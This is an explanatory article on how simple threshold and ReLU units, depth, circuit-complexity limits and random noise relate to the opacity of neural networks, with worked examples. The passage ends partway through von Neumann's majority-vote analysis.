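# Threshold units and random noise in neural networks: why simple local arithmetic gives behaviour that is hard to explain

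## What one artificial neuron computes, and what it means to call a network opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates by repeating one small calculation many times. Each repetition is the work of an artificial neuron, or unit. The unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function such as a threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first version in 1943 as an idealised nerve cell. Large networks of such units now translate languages, recognise images and write software. These abilities come from training rather than explicit programming. Training automatically adjusts the units' stored numbers until the network does well on a set of examples.

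Engineers can write down every step of a large trained network's calculation, including where they add random noise, but nobody can tell by reading the steps what the network will do or why. People who call such a network opaque, or a "black box", usually mean this, although both terms have several meanings.

### One unit by hand

The numbers that go into a unit are its inputs, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Each input has a weight, the number that multiplies it. The unit adds the products to get a weighted sum, and then adds one more constant, the bias b:

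z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

The output is φ(z), where φ is the activation function. The oldest choice for φ is a step function, which gives 1 if z is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A unit with a step function is called a threshold unit because it outputs 1 only if the weighted sum reaches a set value, the threshold. The bias is the threshold with its sign reversed. For example, a threshold of 0.7 means a bias of −0.7, because a sum reaches 0.7 exactly when subtracting 0.7 from it leaves zero or more.

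A unit with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.7 receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 1, −1 and 1.2, so the weighted sum is 1.2. Adding the bias gives z = 0.5. Because z is above zero, the step function outputs 1.

Many modern networks use a different activation function, the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which is max(0, x). It passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a ReLU in place of the step, the same unit outputs 0.5. Two small changes to the inputs bring out the difference:

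| Inputs | z | Output with a step | Output with a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

Nothing about this unit is opaque. In the second row the output is zero because the second input has a negative weight, and raising that input from 1 to 2 lowered the total by 1. Anyone can also work out by hand what the unit will output for inputs that nobody has tried.

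### Layers, training and transformers

A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. In a multilayer perceptron, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A small one might have three inputs, four units in the first layer and two in the second. The first layer then has 12 weights and 4 biases, and the second has 8 weights and 2 biases, for a total of 26 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The second layer is useful because the activation function has a bend. Without it, each layer would only multiply and add, and two rounds of multiplying and adding are equivalent to one round with different numbers, so any number of layers would do no more than a single layer.

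Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which starts with random weights and a loss, a number that measures the network's error. Suppose the ReLU unit above should have output 1.5 for the inputs 2, 1 and 3. It output 0.5, so the squared error is 1. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, the weights go from 0.5, −1 and 0.4 to 0.54, −0.98 and 0.46, and the bias goes from −0.7 to −0.68. The unit now outputs 0.8, and the squared error has dropped to 0.49. This method would not work with a step function, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the calculation would give no direction to move in. In a network, a program works out the slopes layer by layer from the output backwards, and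 repeats the adjustment over many examples. Afterwards, developers test the network on examples that they kept out of training.

Today's language models, which are networks that predict text, mostly use the transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, mixes information between tokens in proportions that it computes from the lists. The second part, a multilayer perceptron, processes each token's list separately. It contains the units described above, usually with a smoother bend than the ReLU. After the last layer, a final set of weighted sums gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next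 token, often partly at random.

The individual calculations stay simple, but there are a lot of them. Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its announcement, Kimi (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access information, lists it as the largest release with public weights up to that time. According to Kimi's model card, the network has 93 layers. In all but one of them, 896 small perceptrons called experts replace the one large perceptron, and the network selects 16 of them for each token. Each expert has 3,072 hidden units, which makes about 250 million units in total. By a rough count, these units contain nearly all of the 2.8 trillion parameters. They are slightly more complicated than the unit described above, because each multiplies two weighted sums together after applying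 a nonlinear function to at least one of them. Processing any one token uses about 104 billion parameters. A person who did one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to process one token.

### Anthropic's remark and what became of it

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) points out that a single neuron does nothing surprising or mysterious, but that it is practically impossible to predict which abilities a large network of neurons will acquire. He quotes a remark by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, to illustrate this. He calls the situation "creation without understanding", and admits that the phrase exaggerates somewhat.

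The remark comes from Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, published in October 2023, and Havlík's version differs from it by a few words. The page says that Anthropic understands the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but adds, "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see." It also gives a reason why looking at the units one at a time does not help much. One unit in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and no obvious label fits all four.

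The remark opened an announcement of progress, though out of context it sounds like an admission of defeat. Anthropic had found a way to break the activity of a small model into more understandable pieces, and it ended the page by expressing the hope that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models would be "engineering rather than science".

Anthropic still describes the problem in much the same way, though it now talks less about neurons and more about activations, the lists of numbers that a network produces between its input and its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) described activations as difficult to understand. It also presented a method for translating them into English, with a warning that the translations can be wrong.

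Researchers' aims have changed more than their view of the problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by taking them apart into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also taken up research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. The team's page still gives its goal as being able to explain the behaviour of large language models.

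This does not show that full understanding is impossible. One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the output may miss more. A team can have good reasons to put off a goal it still thinks it can reach, though a team that expected to finish the original project soon would have less reason to turn away from it.

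### Three things that go by the name of opacity

VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that leading figures in AI admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. "Not fully understanding" a network can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The claim that we cannot look inside a neural network is easily confused with the claim that we have not yet fully understood what we see there. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how modern AI systems work. The options ranged from computer scientists to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. The answer was that nobody does, because AIs are black boxes. James Henry, who had come to give a talk arguing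 that AI is not a black box, agreed that nobody fully understands these systems but objected to the label. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a post on a personal blog, Henry (2026) makes the useful point that the quiz answer combined the two claims.

Someone who uses a model through a company's website can't look inside it because they lack access. They can only send and receive text, and the company has chosen to keep the weights on its own computers. Publishing the weights removes this restriction. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3, read all of its parameters and record the output of every unit.

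That leaves prediction opacity, which means not knowing why a trained network gives the outputs it gives. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it as not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes. Anyone who has the weights can list every multiplication that leads from the input to the output. For the unit with three inputs, that list is enough to explain the output. For a large network, it records how the computer got the answer but leaves out most of what people want from an explanation, such as which features of the input mattered and what the network would do with a different input. Havlík gives the example of a network that recognises cats. Its success rate is easy to measure, but its ability is spread across a great many weights, and inspecting them does not reveal which general pattern of a cat the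 network has learned.

Henry compares the situation to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 nerve cells. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s, and they still argue about what the wiring does. Henry considers this normal for a young science. That may be right, but the example could equally support the opposite view, since four decades with a complete diagram of a very small system have not been enough to settle how it works.

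Learning opacity concerns training instead of the finished network. Stein and Raidl define it as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. One of their examples is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and begins to do well on new ones only after much more training. The standard view of optimisation gave no reason to expect this. Their definition is deliberately broad, whereas an earlier one by Anders Søgaard covered only experts' inability to say how the training data produced the particular weights.

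The designers of a network have complete access to its training. They chose the rule for updating the weights, and they can save every intermediate value. Learning opacity persists even for them, so Stein and Raidl conclude that lack of access cannot fully explain it. They propose treating training as a dynamical system, as physicists do with weather or planetary motion. The weights are the state of the system, gradient descent is the law of motion, the random starting weights are the initial conditions, and the training data are the environment. They trace learning opacity to three properties that such systems often have: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and dependence on the environment. These properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove. That last step is a philosophical argument, and how far it holds depends on how strong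 the three properties are in real networks, which researchers can measure.

Prediction opacity and learning opacity are connected, because training produces the network, and progress on one would probably help with the other. But a researcher might work out exactly what a small trained network does and still not know why training produced that network rather than another that does equally well.

Access is a question for companies and regulators. Prediction opacity and learning opacity are harder to resolve because they remain even when every number in the network is visible. Four kinds of evidence bear on them. Mathematicians have proved what threshold units can compute, how noise affects them, and how hard it is to compute an explanation of their outputs. Experimenters have changed a single number in a network and observed the effect. Others have measured how the abilities of trained models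 change as the models get larger, or tried to analyse their internal workings. Philosophers have asked whether the difference between the simple units and the behaviour of the whole network is a case of emergence, in which a system has properties that its parts lack.

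## Theory: what threshold units can compute alone and in layers

In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of threshold units can do logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the basic operations need one unit each:

| Operation | Output is 1 when | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| NOT | the input is 0 | −1 | 0 |

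A Boolean function turns a list of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. AND, OR and NOT together can express every such function, so networks of threshold units can compute all of them. One way to build such a network is to use a separate unit for each input pattern that should produce a 1. The unit has a weight of 1 for every input that is 1 in its pattern, a weight of −1 for every input that is 0, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s, so it responds only to that pattern. An OR unit then combines the outputs of these units. McCulloch and Pitts also remarked that a network with loops, a tape and a means of reading and writing on it is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

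Researchers have therefore known since 1943 that simple units can together produce complicated behaviour. The harder questions are how many units and layers a task needs, and how far the answers apply to trained networks.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is greater than 0. When only the first input is 1, the sum is w₁ and the output must be 1, so w₁ is at least t. Likewise, w₂ is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is at least 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than t, a contradiction.

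Three units are enough. Two of them look at the inputs, and the third subtracts one result from the other:

| Inputs | Unit A: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | Unit B: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 | Output: A − B ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A computes OR and unit B computes AND. Neither computes exclusive-or, so somebody who examined them separately would not find it. This network is still easy to understand because it is small enough to see that exclusive-or comes from subtracting B from A.

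The same trick works for more inputs. The parity function gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so exclusive-or is parity for two inputs. A network can compute parity for n inputs with n units and an output unit. The first unit responds when at least one input is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on up to n, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their responses. If five inputs are 1, the first five units respond, and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For 30 inputs this takes 30 units and an output unit, while the general recipe of one unit per pattern would take 536,870,912. Since both networks compute the same function, a network's size is a poor guide to how complicated its behaviour is.

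The share of Boolean functions that one threshold unit can compute falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of the 16 functions, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three inputs, it can compute 104 of 256, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3 per cent. Even when one unit can compute a function, it may need weights that are exponentially large in the number of inputs, as Krishnan and Mossel (2026) note in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*.

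### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) is the best-known work on the limits of threshold units. Its main theorems are about a machine that takes an image of black and white points as input, though people often remember the book as a proof about exclusive-or. The machine has a layer of detectors, each of which can compute any Boolean function of a limited number of points. A single threshold unit then weighs the detectors' outputs. A function's order is the smallest limit on points per detector that still allows the machine to compute the function.

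They proved that parity over n points has order n, so at least one detector must see the whole image. The argument is short enough to give in outline:

1. A detector that sees k points can be rewritten as a weighted sum of simpler detectors, each of which checks whether some group of at most k points is entirely black.
2. Rearranging the points does not change the parity of the image. If one machine computes parity, so does every rearranged copy of it, and so does the average of all the copies. In the average, all groups of the same size have the same weight.
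3. An image with m black points contains m(m − 1)/2 entirely black pairs, m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 entirely black triples, and so on. The total that reaches the threshold unit is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. This total must lie below the threshold when m is 0, reach it when m is 1, lie below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. It crosses the threshold n times, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times. So k is at least n.

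They also showed that connectedness, meaning that the black points form a single figure, has an order that grows without limit as the image gets larger.

These theorems are an early, exact example of the gap between local rules and global behaviour. Parity is an extreme case of a global property, because knowing every point but one gives no information about the answer. No weighted vote among local detectors can compute it.

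The theorems do not show that larger networks fail. They do not apply to the parity network above, because every unit in its first layer is connected to every input. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had already shown that a machine with enough unrestricted hidden units (units in the layers before the output) can solve any classification problem. In a 1971 report, Minsky and Papert wrote that virtually nothing was known about what networks with more layers of threshold units could compute, and that they believed such networks could do little more than a perceptron of low order. This was a bad conjecture, but many readers thought the book had proved it, and many people blame the book for the decline of neural network research in the 1970s.

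### One hidden layer can approximate anything continuous

Without a bend between them, two layers do no more than one. If the first computes h = 3x + 1 and the second computes y = 2h − 5, the pair computes y = 6x − 3. For any number of inputs, write W₁ and W₂ for the two layers' tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ for their biases, and the result is

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one table of weights and one list of biases.

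Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a single hidden layer of units with a bend can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as anyone likes. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that this result, the universal approximation theorem, holds for many activation functions, including the ReLU.

For one input, this works because a chain of short straight lines can approximate the function, and ReLUs can form that chain, with one for the initial slope and another for each bend. Ten lines of equal width, which need ten units, approximate x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025.

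The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it puts no useful limit on the number of units and gives no way to find the weights from examples. The method of short lines becomes impractical with many inputs, because a grid with ten steps for each of ten inputs has ten billion cells. A network built this way would also be no easier to understand than the function itself. The ten units for x², for example, store a list of slopes that we could read from the graph.

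### Two hidden layers, exactly, at a price

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, one made of flat pieces that join without gaps. Every such function also has a ReLU network that computes it exactly, without the small error that approximation allows. Until recently, mathematicians did not know how many layers the hardest cases need.

Finding the largest of n numbers is the test case for how many layers a ReLU network needs, because sums and differences of such maxima can express every continuous piecewise linear function. A network can find the largest by comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Each comparison takes three units, since the larger of a and b is ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). With eight numbers, there are four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, for a total of 21 units in three hidden layers.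 Christoph Hertrich and others conjectured that no network could find the largest number in fewer layers than the tournament. A counterexample for five numbers disproved this, and in October 2026 Brunck and colleagues, including Hertrich, proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute any function that a ReLU network of any depth can compute.

Using only two hidden layers makes the network much wider. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives a formula for the size of one such network. For eight numbers, it has 37 units in the first hidden layer and 496,868,850 in the second, while the tournament uses 21 in total. Zimmermann also notes that calculating the explicit weights is computationally intractable when there are many inputs. A mathematician can therefore prove that the network exists, and have a computer check the proof, without being able to write down its weights.

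These numbers are not the minimum. For six inputs, the same formula gives 315,872 units in the second layer, but *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) reports a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. As of October 2026, nobody knew whether the size of the smallest two-layer network that computes the maximum, counting the digits of its weights, grows moderately or extremely fast with the number of inputs.

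The depth a network needs can also depend on whether its weights must be whole numbers, which practitioners rarely consider. With whole-number weights, K hidden layers can find the maximum of at most 2ᴷ inputs, so the tournament uses as few layers as possible. Allowing fractions makes the two-layer version possible.

### Folding the same interval ten times

The tournament gains from depth because each round works on the results of the previous one. A smaller example shows how fast such gains can build up. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and let two ReLU units compute

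T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

The graph of T is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Suppose the output goes into another copy of T. As x covers the left half of the interval, the first copy's output goes from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output traces a complete tent. As x covers the right half, the first copy's output goes from 1 back to 0, so the second copy's output traces another tent in reverse. The result has two tents and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k layers with 2k units produce 2ᵏ pieces.

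Ten layers with 20 units in total give a graph with 1,024 pieces. With one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend to the graph, so 1,024 pieces would need at least 1,023 units.

Each layer also doubles small differences between inputs. Starting from 0.3, the first four layers give 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.301, they give 0.602, 0.796, 0.408 and 0.816. The gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.016. It keeps doubling until the two values land on opposite sides of the fold at 1/2, which happens in the eighth layer. After ten layers the outputs are 0.8 and 0.224. (Random networks can also magnify small differences, though for different reasons.)

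This network's graph has 1,024 pieces, but "fold the interval in half ten times" describes it completely. Someone who had only a list of the pieces might take a while to notice this. A network with many pieces can therefore still be explained, as long as a short description exists and somebody knows it.

Matus Telgarsky used repeated tents to prove a general theorem in 2016. As Krishnan and Mossel summarise it, for every k there is a function that a network with about k³ narrow layers can compute, but that a network with about k layers needs around 2ᵏ units even to approximate. The proof works by counting a function's pieces, which multiply with each added layer but only add up when units are added to the same layer.

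Telgarsky's theorem compares very deep networks with much shallower ones. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that adding a single layer can also greatly reduce the width a network needs. For every fixed depth, there is a function that a network one layer deeper can compute at moderate width, but that a network of the fixed depth computes with substantial error unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof places the data exponentially far from the origin. Shrinking the data back to a normal size would make the function exponentially steep, like the repeated tent, whose slope is 1,024 after ten layers. Safran also proved a result without such extreme steepness, but only for exact computation. Three hidden layers can compute a certain function at moderate width, while two hidden layers need exponentially many units in the first layer to compute it. Brunck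 and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a two-layer network exists for this function, but Safran's shows that the network would be too large to build when there are many inputs.

### How many pieces a typical network has

The tent network's graph has 1,024 pieces because its weights were chosen to produce them. Halving the numbers 2 and 4 in the formula lowers the tent's peak to 1/2. The output then never goes past the fold in the next layer, so every later layer leaves it unchanged. The network still has ten layers and 20 units, but its graph has only two pieces.

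In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that in networks with random weights and biases, under fairly mild conditions, the average number of pieces along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. How the units are arranged in layers makes little difference. For a network the size of the tent example, this suggests tens of pieces rather than 1,024. They also counted the pieces in small networks during training, and the number stayed far below the theoretical maximum.

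This result considerably weakens one popular explanation of why deep networks are hard to understand, which is that depth produces exponentially many pieces. Depth can do that, but there is little reason to think it usually does. Real networks also have thousands of inputs, so the number of pieces across the whole input space can be enormous even if a line through it crosses relatively few. That complexity still needs explaining, but it doesn't come from the repeated folding in Telgarsky's construction.

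Typical networks can be compared by the functions they compute as well as by their number of pieces. Safran, Grillo and Montúfar have shown that, for whole ranges of weights, a deep network computes a function that no shallower network with typical weights can match, however wide it is. A shallower network with specially chosen weights could still match it. Depth can therefore matter in typical networks even where it does not multiply the number of pieces.

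### Threshold circuits and transformers

Theoretical computer scientists study networks of threshold units as threshold circuits, and ask how the size of a circuit must grow as the input gets longer. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The units, or gates, may compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and may have any number of inputs. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights that responds when at least half of its inputs are 1. The class without majority gates is called AC⁰. Parity is in TC⁰, because the network that counts 1s computes it, but a theorem from the 1980s shows that it is not in AC⁰.

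TC⁰ matters for language models because a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, however long its text is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit family in TC⁰ can reproduce the result of a single forward pass, or one run through all the layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the conditions as a fixed depth and numbers whose precision grows at most with the logarithm of the text's length. The attention step computes a weighted average, which fixed-depth threshold circuits can also do. If the precision is fixed, the transformer can no longer count without limit, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that it falls within AC⁰.

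So, in terms of how computation scales with input length, one pass of a transformer can do no more than a shallow circuit of threshold units. Such a circuit may be unable to track five objects through a long series of rearrangements, as in a shell game with five cups. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. *M²RNN* (2026), a paper on a rival design, claims that transformers cannot express such tasks in one pass. That follows only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Most researchers believe it is, but the paper does not state this assumption.

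The proofs that would settle such questions are called lower bounds, because they show that a problem needs at least a certain number of gates. There are surprisingly few for threshold circuits. Researchers know of problems that three layers solve easily and two layers cannot, but only when the weights of the two-layer circuit are not too large. With unrestricted weights, the best result that Krishnan and Mossel cite is that a certain function needs roughly n^1.5 gates in two layers, which is far from exponential. In July 2026 they called finding any explicit problem outside TC⁰ a central open problem. In August, Safran listed as open whether four layers, or any larger fixed number, are ever exponentially better than three.

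AI systems have since proved several famous lower bounds for other kinds of circuit. OpenAI's October 2026 release included a new bound for three-layer circuits of AND and OR gates that passed a limit that had stood for decades, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute a quantity called the permanent, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Neither result covers circuits with majority gates.

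Part of the difficulty of proving lower bounds on circuit size bears directly on opacity. Cryptographers have designed functions whose outputs, they believe, no efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. Four-layer threshold circuits with a moderate number of gates can compute these functions. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that most known methods of proving lower bounds would also produce such a test if they worked against these circuits. If the cryptographers are right, those methods cannot prove lower bounds for these circuits.

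It also follows that a small four-layer network of threshold units can look entirely random to anyone who sees only its inputs and outputs, so no amount of watching would help them predict its next answer. Someone who has the weights can still compute that answer by running the network. Whether the weights also make the answer easy to explain is a separate mathematical question.

Results about ReLU networks face the same obstacle, because two ReLUs can imitate a threshold unit. If z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is zero or more and 0 when z is negative. Krishnan and Mossel use this to show that even a weak theorem on the benefit of depth, for ReLU networks with yes-or-no answers and weights of limited precision, would give a lower bound for TC⁰. They avoid the obstacle by requiring exact real numbers as output. Their function is a product of n factors, and each input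 bit selects one of two values for its factor. A narrow network with n + 1 layers computes the product exactly. A network with d layers of w units can do so only if wᵈ is at least on the order of 2ⁿ. But computing a rounded answer, even one correct to thousands of digits, is in TC⁰, so a shallow circuit of moderate size can do it. Physical computers store only finitely many digits, so the theorem is hard to apply to real networks.

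### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Of the two kinds of theorem about what networks can compute, only impossibility theorems apply directly to trained networks. If no choice of weights can do something, then the weights that training finds can't do it either. For example, if a task is outside TC⁰, no amount of training will produce a transformer that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's conditions and solves the task in one pass at every input length. This doesn't rule out solving the task at any one length, though, because a big enough network could store the answers to all short inputs.

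A theorem that some choice of weights can compute a function gives much weaker grounds for predicting what a trained network will do. The universal approximation theorem, the tent network and the two-layer maximum are all results of this kind. These proofs don't show that gradient descent leads to the weights they describe.

For transformers, there are theorems both about what some setting of the weights can compute and about what training can learn. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can run through its layers many times, so the limit on a single pass no longer applies. With weights set by hand, it can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) contrasts this with a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about learning. In their mathematical model of training, with a finite alphabet and a standard way of marking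 each token's position, such a transformer can learn a task in a way that carries over to longer inputs only if the task is in TC⁰. The model is an idealisation, and actual training might do better or worse. But if it is roughly right, and assuming that tracking the five cups is outside TC⁰, a transformer that has learned to track them through short series of rearrangements will keep failing at some longer ones, even though there are weights that would get every length right.

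## Theory: what random noise does to a threshold unit

The units described so far always give the same output for the same inputs. Real networks also involve chance, most of which engineers add on purpose. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main sources of randomness in training, including the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout. Some networks also contain units that fire at random, and in many language models chance affects how numbers are rounded and how a program picks the next token.

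| Where chance enters | What is random | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inside units | Whether a unit outputs 1 or 0 | Training and use, mostly in older designs |
| Initial weights | The values that training starts from | Once, before training |
| Order of the training data | Which examples share a training step | Every training step |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off | Every training step |
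| Rounding | Whether a number goes up or down to a value the computer can store | Mainly training with very short numbers |
| Choice of output | Which token comes next | Use |

A program usually generates these random choices from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence. Anyone who records the seed can repeat the run and list every random choice and multiplication. However, some fast hardware routines have no seed, and their results vary slightly from run to run. In the library that Summers and Dinneen tested, developers could switch this variation off, but doing so reduced speed by about 15 per cent.

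Random noise therefore mainly changes a unit's average output and hides very little of the calculation. When we average over many draws, zero-mean noise cancels out in a weighted sum but generally not in a threshold or other nonlinear function. Most of the results below follow from this.

### From a hard step to a smooth curve

Suppose a threshold unit has a weighted sum h and a threshold t. Before comparing the two, we add noise sε to the sum. The number s sets the scale of the noise, and ε comes from the logistic distribution, which has a bell shape much like the Gaussian. The probability that ε is at most x is

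sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The unit outputs 1 if h + sε is at least t, which means that ε must be at least (t − h)/s. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so this is as likely as ε being at most (h − t)/s. Therefore

P(output is 1) = sigmoid((h − t)/s).

The hard step has become a smooth curve, and the noise scale sets how gradual the curve is:

| h − t | No noise | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 1 |
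|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0.7% | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.3% | 88% | 62% |

Gaussian noise gives a slightly different S-shaped curve. In general, the curve is the cumulative distribution of whatever symmetric noise we add.

Such a unit is called stochastic. We cannot predict any single output with certainty, but we know the probability of a 1 exactly, and the share of 1s approaches it over many trials. The smooth curve also lets gradient descent train the unit, which it cannot do with a hard step. The firing probability p has slope p(1 − p)/s, which is never zero, so a program can calculate how a small change in a weight would change the average output.

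A network of sigmoid units still differs from a network of stochastic units, because sigmoid units pass on probabilities while stochastic units pass on 0s and 1s. Replacing a stochastic unit's output with its average keeps later averages exact only until the signal reaches a nonlinear function, such as a threshold. Suppose a stochastic unit fires half the time and feeds a noiseless threshold unit through a weight of 1, and the second unit's threshold is 0.6. The second unit never fires if it receives the average, 0.5, but fires half the time if it receives the actual 0s and 1s.

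### Boltzmann machines and Hopfield networks

Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley developed the Boltzmann machine in the 1980s. It is a network of stochastic units whose connections run both ways with the same weight. The program repeatedly picks a unit i at random and computes its sum, zᵢ, from the units that are currently on. It then sets the unit to 1 with probability sigmoid(zᵢ/T), where T is the noise scale, called the temperature by analogy with physics.

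Each state of the network, meaning each pattern of 0s and 1s, has a number called its energy:

E = −(sum of wᵢⱼ over all pairs of units that are both on) − (sum of bᵢ over all units that are on).

Turning on unit i lowers the energy by zᵢ. If the network runs for long enough, the probability of finding it in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). For two states that differ only in unit i, this formula makes the one with the unit on e^(zᵢ/T) times as likely as the other. The update rule turns the unit on with probability sigmoid(zᵢ/T) and off otherwise, and the ratio of those two probabilities is also e^(zᵢ/T). So once the states have the probabilities in the formula, further updates don't change those probabilities. The noise also lets the network get from any state to any other, so it approaches these probabilities from every starting point.

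For example, take two units, each with a bias of −1, joined by a weight of 2.5:

| State | Energy | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 30% | 12% |
| Only the first on | 1 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Only the second on | 1 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Both on | −0.5 | 49% | 88% |

As the temperature falls to zero, the sigmoid turns back into a hard step and the machine becomes a Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. If no sum is exactly zero, every change lowers the energy, and since there are only finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing. Hopfield used the stopping points as memories. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it can settle into the complete one.

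A noiseless network can also settle in a state that doesn't have the lowest energy. In the example, if both units are off at the start, each has a sum of −1 and stays off, even though the state with both on has lower energy. At a temperature of 0.25, each update has a 1.8 per cent chance of turning a unit on, so the pair eventually leaves that state. At a temperature of 1, the chance is 27 per cent, but the pair also spends much more time in higher-energy states. Simulated annealing, a common compromise, starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly.

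Boltzmann machines are unusual in having an exact law for the behaviour of the whole network, and it can be derived from the local rule in a few lines. The law is hard to use because calculating the probability of a single state requires dividing by a sum over every possible state, and a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ of them. In practice, people usually run the network and count how often the outcomes of interest occur. The difficulty comes from the number of states rather than the noise, which the formula already accounts for completely.

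### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Noise can also come from faulty hardware. In the early 1950s, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a learning machine from about 40 randomly connected artificial synapses and 300 vacuum tubes. The machine kept working even though tubes failed regularly. In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to get this kind of reliability by design.

His method relies on majority votes, each taken by a threshold unit with three inputs. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the unit itself gives the opposite of the correct majority with probability ε. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

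ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

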